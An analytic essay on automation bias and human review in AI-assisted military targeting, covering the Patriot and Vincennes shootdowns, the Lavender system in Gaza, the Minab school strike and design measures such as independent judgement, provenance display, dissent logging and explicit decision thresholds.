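The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew, watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

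The British inquiry blamed several things. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew's training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures. They say an error in an automated aid started it and an established habit of relying on the automated settings contributed to it.

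The crew that shot down the Tornado looked at the screen, and the one further check available to them seemed to confirm what it showed, so it would be unfair to blame inattention. The aircraft didn't answer their identification query, but this was weak evidence, because a hostile missile and a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would both fail to answer. Looking more carefully at the same symbol probably wouldn't have saved the Tornado, but a radio call to someone with a different radar picture might have.

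Relying too little on a machine can be just as deadly. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, however, groups the Vincennes with the Patriot, as accidents in which people misconstrued information from an automated system. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a clearer display helps a crew who misread the machine but may do little for one who have already made up their minds.

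### Proportionality and the number on the screen

In all these cases there was a fact to get right, such as whether the aircraft was hostile, but no photograph can settle whether an attack would be proportionate.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes an imaginary commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. The score is at best the probability that the target is labelled correctly. It does not show how many people live nearby, or whether destroying the target would justify killing them. Under such pressure, a commander could easily mistake the score for an answer to the legal question.

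Some legal scholars see this as part of a trend, going back to the Vietnam War, of treating what armies can count as what matters. They argue that proportionality calls for a commander's experience, good faith and sense of the situation. Software has to turn these into quantities, and harms that are hard to count, such as displacement or lost livelihoods, tend to be left out. Others consider software unfit to recommend a verdict on proportionality, because finding statistical patterns in old data is a different activity from weighing lives against a military advantage. Software that only supplies information can still distort the commander's judgement if the information is unreliable or biased, or if nobody can see how the software arrived at it.

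Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, fear that decision-support systems will change how armed forces read the law, shifting their effort from reducing harm to justifying it. Proportionality applies only to the harm that remains after precautions. But if a screen shows four expected civilian deaths in green because the commander's limit is five, the officer might approve the strike without asking whether the number would be zero after dark. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that human judgement may also become procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

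These arguments rest mostly on reasoning about law and software. The Israeli experiment is some evidence against them, since its participants were most wary of the software when the collateral damage was high. It doesn't refute them, because people can be wary of the software and still weigh the harm badly.

Defenders of decision-support systems can also reply that unaided human judgement has a poor record. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. No algorithm was involved, and Ramos thinks that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions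 might have changed the outcome. He still wants people to make the lethal decision in close combat.

The reply is also persuasive for proportionality. A tired or vengeful commander can call almost any number of deaths acceptable, and a justification based on experience is difficult to examine afterwards. Investigators can at least compare an estimate of four deaths with what happened. The sensible worry is that the estimate will replace the commander's decision. A commander who has to explain why four deaths would be acceptable for this particular radar can use the estimate and still take responsibility for the decision.

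Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about the quality of any one decision. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike everything. He contrasts a human staff that might identify a hundred legitimate targets in a year with a system that could generate fifty a day. Even if every strike passed the proportionality test, the total destruction could be far greater than before. Better checking can't prevent this, because the targets are lawful. His argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether an army in a bitter war would destroy much less without the software.

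### Fifty errors in a thousand targets

In an invented example, software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors lets 10 wrong targets through, while one who defers to the machine and catches 20 percent lets 40 through.

Too much suspicion also does harm. If the first reviewer also rejects 10 percent of the 950 correct recommendations, the force loses 95 sound targets to stop 40 bad ones. Many people would accept that to spare civilians, but if the targets are launchers that are firing at a city, people will also die because the 95 were rejected.

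The reviewer sees nineteen correct recommendations for every wrong one, and soon learns that approving is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can therefore make people check less carefully. If an upgrade cuts the errors from 50 to 20 but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 40 percent of those 20, she approves 12 wrong targets, compared with 10 before the upgrade.

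So far the calculation has assumed that every error is visible in the material the reviewer reads. Often it isn't. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors come from out-of-date records, the probable cause of the Minab strike, and that the reviewer opens the same records to check them. A building that was a barracks ten years ago is still a barracks in the file. She can read the entry for ten seconds or for an hour, and nothing in it will tell her that the building is now a school. Only the other 20 errors, such as misread photographs, are there for her to find. The number she catches is then

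errors caught = total errors × share visible in her evidence × share of the visible errors she notices.

| Reviewer | Errors visible to her | Share she notices | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with independent evidence | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Half-attentive, with independent evidence | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Perfect, with the machine's records | 20 | 100% | 30 |
| Careful, with the machine's records | 20 | 80% | 34 |
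| Deferential, with independent evidence | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| Deferential, with the machine's records | 20 | 20% | 46 |

Doubling either visibility or attention doubles the number of errors caught. A half-attentive reviewer with independent evidence does better than a fully attentive one who has only the machine's records. But independent evidence does little good if the reviewer barely looks at it, as the 40 wrong approvals show.

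The same arithmetic applies to a second reviewer. Suppose the careful reviewer with the machine's records has let 34 wrong targets through, and an equally careful colleague checks the same files. Only 4 of the 34 errors are visible in those files, and he catches about 3 of them, so about 31 wrong targets remain. If he also has new photographs that would expose all 34 errors, about 7 remain.

The experiments can't supply real values for the table. In the aircraft task, people looked at the picture and committed to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas the officer sees the recommendation first. It also tested only attention, because in the easier rounds the evidence needed to catch the mistake was always on the screen.

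Evidence can also be less independent than it looks. Ramos had three sources that agreed, but men who know from the radio that the enemy is closing in may be more likely to see an enemy in any movement. The officer reviewing a targeting file might find that an analyst's report, a map label and the software's recommendation all identify the building as a barracks. If the analyst and the mapmaker both relied on the same old database entry, the report and the label count as only one source.

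## What went wrong when people approved targets at machine speed?

Two cases dominate the debate about AI-assisted strikes, and in both, people formally approved the targets. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly approved attacks on men whose names came from software. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, including a primary school. Neither military has published its records, so the public knows both cases mainly through journalists and the unnamed officers and officials who talked to them.

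### Gaza: twenty seconds per name

The Israeli military used two main systems to produce targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender lists people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the May 2021 war its new software produced 100 a day.

Most of what is known about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. By their account, Lavender was trained on surveillance data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People above a cut-off became potential targets. At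 its peak the list held about 37,000 names, though one officer said the number changed all the time as the military moved the cut-off.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that roughly 90 percent had a link to Hamas. After that, the officers said, the military let them adopt the list without looking at the raw intelligence behind each name. They typically spent about 20 seconds on a low-ranking target, mostly to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

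If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. This figure is not a count of people killed by mistake, because the military did not strike everyone on the list. The true error rate may have been higher. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so someone could have links to it without being a fighter, and one source complained that the training data had included civil defence workers. Each time commanders lowered the cut-off, they also added people whose identification was less certain.

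The check for a man's voice or name could catch only one kind of error. The officers described others it would miss, such as a man who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. According to Abraham, the military then preferred to strike low-ranking targets at home, and in the first weeks it accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each of them, so a strike on a misidentified man could kill his whole family.

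The Israeli military denied the central claim. In a statement to the Guardian, which had published the same officers' accounts, it said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said the result was not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition.

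The denial is hard to reconcile with an early 2023 talk by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In the talk, which the Guardian later reported, he described using machine learning to find members of Hamas, though he also said that people made the decisions. The dispute about checking is harder to settle. A directive shows only what analysts were supposed to do, and six officers are too few to represent a whole military. Without the approval logs, outsiders can't tell how common the 20-second check was.

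Later reporting has supported the claim about permissive rules but has done less to settle how accurate Lavender was. The New York Times reported in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024) that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after Hamas's attack that day, but said it had followed the law. The newspaper reported in 2025 that Israel had used a new audio tool in October 2023 to find the rough location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The resulting strike killed Biari, its intended target, and, by Airwars' count, more than 125 civilians.

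In August 2025 Emma Graham-Harrison and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian on a classified Israeli database. In May of that year it listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, which was 17 percent of the overall death toll of about 53,000. The military disputed the figures, and they leave out fighters it could not name. They also don't measure how often Lavender was wrong, because a bomb that hits the right man at home kills his relatives and neighbours too.

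All this may still be consistent with the Israeli experiment in which military personnel showed no automation bias. If Abraham's sources are right, the officers were not mistaken about the machine's reliability. Their commanders had measured its error rate, accepted it and told them they didn't need to look further. One officer said he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. Someone in that position can approve a name every 20 seconds even if they thoroughly distrust the software.

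### Minab: how a school stayed on a target list

The school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, never moved, which made it more like the radar on the hill than a launcher that has just appeared. US analysts had about ten years to notice that it was a school.

The building was originally part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the base was a lawful target. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared and three public entrances opened. A sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school, called Shajareh Tayyebeh, also had a website with photographs of the girls and an entry in a local business listing, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

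US intelligence analysts recorded the changes at the site in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. The fullest account comes from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, based on more than two dozen current and former officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* retells it in detail.

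That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. Such reviews may do harm, because a target that has passed several looks safer to strike than one nobody has examined.

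It isn't clear who was responsible for correcting the school's entry. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) explains that each site in the database is assigned to an agency that must keep its entry current. For the school, that was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. When its data are old, officers are supposed to check them against newer imagery, but according to a later New York Times report, cited by NDTV, they used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. This is odd, because a commercial image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and painted walls. Perhaps the officers' images were poorer, or the school was visible and nobody recognised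 it.

The New Indian Express, retelling a Bloomberg report, writes that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days. Analysts could not update every record, so they began with mobile and more dangerous targets and left fixed sites until last. That order made sense for catching targets that might have moved, but not for catching buildings whose use might have changed.

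Commanders set aside alerts that the intelligence behind their targets was old. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts prompting users to verify old information again. Two sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that commanders set the alerts aside for "expediency", and these sources believe that the decision contributed directly to the strike. An alert about age could not have shown that the building was a school, but it would have shown which information to check. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, however, so a large part of the target list may have had alerts.

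Officials told Bloomberg that the uncorrected entry went into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and that the site was among those recommended for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed it. Investigators found that confidence in the military label remained high throughout. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, places the failure in target development, the second phase of the targeting cycle, and points out that a lawyer who relies on an outdated label to review a target will not discover that the label is wrong.

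Two further checks might have helped. US doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Reviewers could also have asked for software that compares old and new satellite pictures, which is good at spotting a new wall. Nobody has said publicly whether either check took place.

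### The missing specialists

The US military also once had about 200 people working to reduce civilian harm, roughly 30 of them at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had directed the Pentagon to create in late 2022. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites former personnel who told ProPublica that Hegseth's Pentagon eliminated about 90 percent of this work. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of the posts.

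No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such a review was not mandatory, so even a full team might not have looked at this building. If the team had checked the same database, it would have found the same wrong entry.

The stronger case against the cuts concerns the no-strike list, the Pentagon's record of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected places. In the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), Wes Bryant, who led a branch at the centre, said the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating that list. A correct entry could have contradicted the target database. But Bryant also said the list was well known to be out of date when he worked at the Pentagon, so the cuts removed people who were trying to fix a weakness that already existed.

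### The strike and the dead

When news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, the school's staff decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. Some parents were at the gate when the missiles arrived. The missiles were American Tomahawk cruise missiles. Accounts differ on whether two or three struck the site, and the Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself.

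The death toll is also uncertain. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, most of them children. Iranian state media settled on 168, but it isn't clear whom that number covers. The Associated Press gives it as the total, while Cohen gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

According to Associated Press, Airwars has identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. Airwars has published their names with details such as their jobs and relatives, and puts the total between 157 and 168. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says a UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. The named count is the most reliable minimum because others can check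 it.

### How much was AI to blame?

In March 2026 most officials who spoke to the press blamed people. The New York Times reported that investigators had looked at whether AI was at fault, and that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. The newspaper described a similar mistake in 1999, long before Maven, when the CIA used outdated maps and told the military that the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people.

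In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports the same account from former military officials, who said the base had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite images, or simply an internet search, could have revealed the school. That is a good argument for using such tools, but it doesn't establish what Maven, which the staff did use, contributed to the mistake.

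Bloomberg's sources, some of whom took part in the Pentagon's inquiry, were more critical of the software's role. They said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that military users' idea of what such tools do often differs from what the contract says.

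The two accounts can be reconciled. Former officials explained the source of the error, a record that people had failed to update. Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody caught it. If an analyst thinks the software will warn her about old data, she takes the absence of a warning as a sign that the data are current. This would be an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the aircraft experiments did not test. Palantir's claim about its contract and the officials' claim about the staff can both be true.

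The alerts that CNN reported are harder to fit with this explanation. If the targeting platform warned people that the data were old, it is unclear why anyone would have needed Maven to do so. The people who saw the alerts may not have been the people who relied on Maven. Some officials may also prefer to blame software rather than the commanders who dismissed the warnings, just as Palantir has a commercial reason to blame the data. The Pentagon's report might settle this, but Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections.

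Reports also conflict about what the language model Claude did inside Maven:

- The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.
- Military Times has it ranking targets and drafting legal justifications.
- The New York Times says that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.
- Albergotti describes a tool that scans and summarises documents.
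- heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets.

Some of these differences probably arise because journalists use "Claude", "Maven" and "AI" interchangeably. The Washington Post, for example, attributes the suggested targets, coordinates and rankings to Maven, and describes Claude as partly powering it. None of the reports shows that Claude handled the school's file. Even if Claude did, its summary of a wrong record would have been wrong unless someone had also given it the 2019 note or internet access.

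We also don't know what difference Maven made to this target. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site hadn't been on a target list before Maven. In that case planners might have struck it without AI, as they struck the embassy in Belgrade. But a slower staff would have had to choose fewer targets for the first day, and might have left out a minor naval building or looked at it for longer. The strongest claim the evidence supports is that Maven quickly added an old mistake to a very long target list, and that some people trusted it to do a check it didn't do.

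### Would a second look have helped?

After the strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it can recheck the intelligence behind a target. According to a Bloomberg source quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the new tools are meant to "identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some targeting experts have also suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps, with a person looking into any mismatch.

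How much such tools help depends on what they read. A program that only rechecked the same database would have found an entry for a military site and nothing to contradict it, while one that could also read the 2019 note or a public map would probably have found the school. No published results show which of these the new tools resemble, or how many real targets they wrongly reject. The tools could also make the original problem worse if staff conclude, with better grounds than before, that checking for old data is now the software's job.

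The same remedy would not have worked equally well in Gaza. By the officers' account, intelligence that might have exposed a wrong name often existed there, but nobody had to look at it. An hour with the raw intelligence might have shown that a phone had changed hands, but 20 seconds was too short to find out. In Minab, several kinds of specialist examined the target, but they relied on the same wrong record as the software. A recent photograph or an internet search might have revealed the school within minutes.

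More evidence would also have resolved the question more easily in Minab, because a playground is visible from space. Satellite images can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group, and even a careful analyst may have only intercepted calls and an informant's word to go on. A thorough review would probably still have missed some of the roughly 3,700 wrong names. For these people, the cut-off commanders set and the number of deaths they would accept around each target would have mattered more than the review.

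In both cases, senior people reportedly knew about the weakness before the strikes. The Israeli military's sample had shown that about one name in ten was wrong, and US commanders had alerts that their data were old. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from making quick decisions under attack, especially in a war that a country starts by choice. The school had been on its site for about ten years, and the United States chose the day the war began.

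## How can a system be built so that a person's decision counts?

The mistaken US strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 had causes beyond outdated maps. An intelligence officer had the street address of the intended target, the Yugoslav arms agency, but not its coordinates, and worked them out with a land-navigation method that gives only an approximate position. The resulting coordinates were those of the embassy, about 300 metres away. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA director Tenet (1999) admitted to Congress that three CIA meetings reviewed the proposal and no one questioned the method.

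AI played no part in this, but software that recommends targets can leave a reviewer in the same position. Designers can change what she sees, the order she sees it in, and who can stop the file. There is little public evidence of how these measures perform in war, so the evidence for them comes mostly from accidents and from experiments in other fields, especially medicine.

### Show the source and age of every fact

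The Belgrade file contained no warning that the target's location was an estimate, and the mistake, as Tenet put it, "took on the mantle of fact". Every claim in such a file should have a source, a date and a method attached. For the radar on the hill, the officer would then see that the label came from image software and last week's satellite picture, while the site's function came from a database entry that nobody had confirmed for nine years. The software should also trace reports to their origin, so that three documents copying one entry appear as one source.

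Labels should also include only what the software has established. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that the attack killed two farm labourers and that a third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The software had found a vehicle but had not established whether it was hostile, and a good display would have shown that this was still unknown.

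Commanders set aside alerts before the Minab strike, which suggests that warnings alone are weak. A stronger design locks the file until someone obtains newer evidence or signs a statement that the strike should go ahead without it.

Long explanations may not help either. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. So clicking "air-defence radar" should open the photograph and its date rather than a paragraph of reasons.

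### Make the reviewer judge first

An officer who sees a box marked "air-defence radar" before she has examined the picture may look only for signs that the label is right. Designers can instead show her the unmarked picture first, ask her to record a judgement, and then reveal the recommendation.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, studied trainee teachers in China working through twelve classroom cases, with misleading AI advice in half of them. Some judged each case before seeing the advice, while others saw the advice first. Those who judged first had about 60 percent lower odds of fully copying a misleading recommendation. They did slightly worse when the advice was good. That difference may be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss.

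In another version, the software stays silent unless it disagrees with the reviewer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes an experiment in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. When wrong advice contradicted a correct answer, they kept their answer 84 percent of the time. But they also kept 41 percent of their wrong answers when the advice was right, and overall they did not do significantly better than people who got advice every time. In targeting, this tendency to keep a first answer protects civilians if the officer first decided to hold fire, but endangers them if she first decided to strike.

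Judging first sometimes fails. According to *AI Watchdog*, three similar measures did not reduce bias among 373 people who used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients would become violent. That task resembles judging whether a man on a list is a militant. People can look again at two faces or at a radar, but they cannot tell for certain from a patient's file what he will do. Judging first is therefore likely to work better for sites than for people.

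The officer should also record what action she would take, as well as what she thinks the site is. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee doctors assessed breast scans with AI estimates. When they classified a scan correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment to fit the estimate in 19.4 percent of cases. An officer could likewise write "probably a weather radar" and approve the strike anyway. If she has also committed to an action, she and her commander will at least notice that she changed her mind.

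### Use different evidence and a second reviewer

The Belgrade file went through several checks, but they were circular. Reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target. They also looked for protected buildings nearby and found none, because every database still had the embassy at its old address, about four miles away. Nobody asked the American officials who had served in Belgrade and knew that the embassy had moved.

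For an independent check, the staff could use a new photograph, a public map or someone who has been there. Somebody also has to maintain the records. Tenet said that database work was often the first thing agencies cut when money was tight. After the bombing, the agencies promised to update critical entries rapidly and to report whenever a foreign embassy moved. Minab suggests that agencies stop keeping such promises over time, or that the promises never covered schools.

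A second reviewer who forms an independent view can also help. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with AI, using ten existing datasets on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake headlines. In the usual method, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The second method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate.

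For targeting, though, the most important result is one the average doesn't show: separate judgements did about 12 points worse than advice when the AI was wrong. People who had answered correctly and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 80 percent of the time, whereas the tiebreaker rejected the AI's mistake only 47 percent of the time. Separate judgements still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases and the comparison counted all errors equally.

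A targeting staff can keep the separate judgements and drop the majority vote. A target goes forward only if everyone agrees, and any disagreement sends the file back for more evidence. Suppose the software wrongly approves 5 of every 100 invalid sites, and the reviewer wrongly approves 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 in 100 gets past both. This rule also delays some valid targets. If the software and the reviewer each reject 10 percent of valid sites, 19 percent will go back.

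In Berger and colleagues' data, 22 to 49 percent of cases needed a tiebreaker. Few staffs could spare a second reviewer that often, so it makes sense to reserve one for high-risk targets, such as sites near homes, sites with old records and all individuals. The second reviewer should be the most skilled analyst, since accuracy in the study rose considerably when the second person was a strong performer.

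### Record dissent, and let it stop the aircraft

One CIA officer doubted the Belgrade target. He had nothing to do with the file and heard about it by chance, but he remembered seeing that the arms agency was a block away. Three days before the strike he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his view, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. He rang Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way, and the people there thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target. The senior managers who might have stopped the strike never heard of the problem.

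If an analyst can attach an objection to a target's file, the objection doesn't depend on his being at his desk. The system could then block the target's release until a named superior has answered the objection in writing. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan wants logs to link every stage, from collecting data to reviewing the strike afterwards, to identifiable people. That would help investigators trace a fault years later. But if commanders punish people who hold up a strike, junior analysts won't record their objections.

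The last safeguard is a check just before launch, with the power to abort. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that such late interventions are the least reliable way to correct a system's errors, because the operator is under stress, has little time and knows no more than the software does. This is a good argument against asking someone to decide the whole case again in the final minute, but it is less convincing against a narrower check of whether anything has changed since the approval. In Belgrade, a rule that the aircraft must turn back if an objection is unanswered would have been enough to stop the strike, even if the person in charge of the mission did not know where the embassy was.

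### How sure is sure enough?

Santoro's main example is a white van that appears on the road after intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. If soldiers fire at every white van, they will kill traders and families, but if they never fire, they may let a bomb through. Santoro argues that accountable leaders should set the balance between these two errors in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because operators under pressure will each set it differently.

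He adds that contextual clues that can guide an operator can also go into a model, and that an operator is unlikely to cope with a situation too new for the model. That goes too far, because a soldier might notice wedding ribbons on the van that nobody thought to include in the training data. But noticing the ribbons doesn't settle how much doubt is acceptable, and leaders can decide that beforehand.

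A simple rule makes the choice explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the target is valid, *W* the loss from a wrongful strike and *M* the loss from a missed threat. If the force strikes, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it holds fire, the expected loss is *p* × *M*. Striking is no worse than holding when the first is no larger than the second, so the rule is:

strike only if *p* ≥ *W* / (*W* + *M*).

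If leaders consider a wrongful strike 19 times as bad as a missed threat, then *W* = 19*M* and the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. At a probability of 0.90, the expected loss is 1.9*M* from striking and 0.9*M* from holding, so the force holds. At 0.97, the expected losses are 0.57*M* and 0.97*M*, so the rule permits the strike.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from the error rate a military accepts how it weighs a wrongful strike against a missed threat. By the Israeli officers' account, the military acted on a list of names that it believed to be about 90 percent right. On average, that means treating a wrongful strike as at most nine times as bad as a missed threat. Few leaders would want to defend such a ratio in public, which is a good reason to require them to write it down. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposes something similar for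 autonomous weapons in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas. Commanders would set the weights, the system would log them, and the commander who set them would answer for mistakes.

### What the rule leaves out

On its own, the rule would permit almost any strike if *M* were large enough. If a missed threat were nine times as bad as a wrongful strike, the threshold would fall to 0.1. IHL doesn't allow this, because it bans attacking civilians whatever the attacker stands to gain. So a commander can use the rule to hold fire when the law would permit a strike, but not to justify a strike the law forbids. The rule also concerns only whether the target is valid. An attack on a genuine radar may still be disproportionate because of the families living below it.

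The rule also allows only two choices, although a third, looking again, is often better. Suppose *p* is 0.96 and *W* is still 19*M*. Striking is then the choice under the rule, with an expected loss of 0.04 × 19*M*, or 0.76*M*. A check that revealed the truth would remove that loss, so it would be worth making unless the delay caused a loss more than about three-quarters as large as that from missing the threat. Taking a new photograph of a radar that never moves would cause a far smaller loss.

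Small risks also add up across a list of targets. If a list contains 1,000 targets and each has a probability of exactly 0.95 of being legitimate, the rule permits all of them and about 50 strikes will be wrongful. Leaders who accept the risk for one target may not accept the total risk, and might want a separate limit on it.

The hardest problem is putting a number on the value of lives. *W* can't be the same for an empty warehouse and a school with more than a hundred children inside. Leaders could set different thresholds, such as 0.95 for remote sites and 0.99 near homes. A threshold of 0.99 implies that *W* is 99*M*. Many people find such ratios repugnant, and the numbers can make a guess look precise. But an armed force that refuses to name a ratio still strikes at some level of doubt, and that level is harder to challenge without a number.

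### When the confidence score is wrong

The rule requires a reliable *p*, but software often supplies only a confidence score. The score is calibrated if it matches how often detections are correct, so that about 90 of every 100 detections scored 0.90 are correct.

In a 2021 US Air Force experiment, a target recognition program was far more confident than it was accurate. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. It performed badly when it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 news article, quotes Major General Daniel Simpson as saying that the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident. He blamed the training data.

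If leaders set *W* at 9*M*, the threshold is 0.90. A hundred detections with that score would all pass, and 75 of them would be wrong. The loss would be 75 × 9*M*, or 675*M*, compared with 25*M* for holding fire every time. A threshold of 0.95 would stop these detections, but an overconfident program can just as easily produce a score of 0.96.

Pentagon figures published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, but they don't show whether its scores were calibrated. A program that is right 60 percent of the time and gives a score of 0.60 would never reach the threshold, so it would be of little use, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. If the same program gave a score of 0.96, it would be dangerous because the score would overstate its accuracy.

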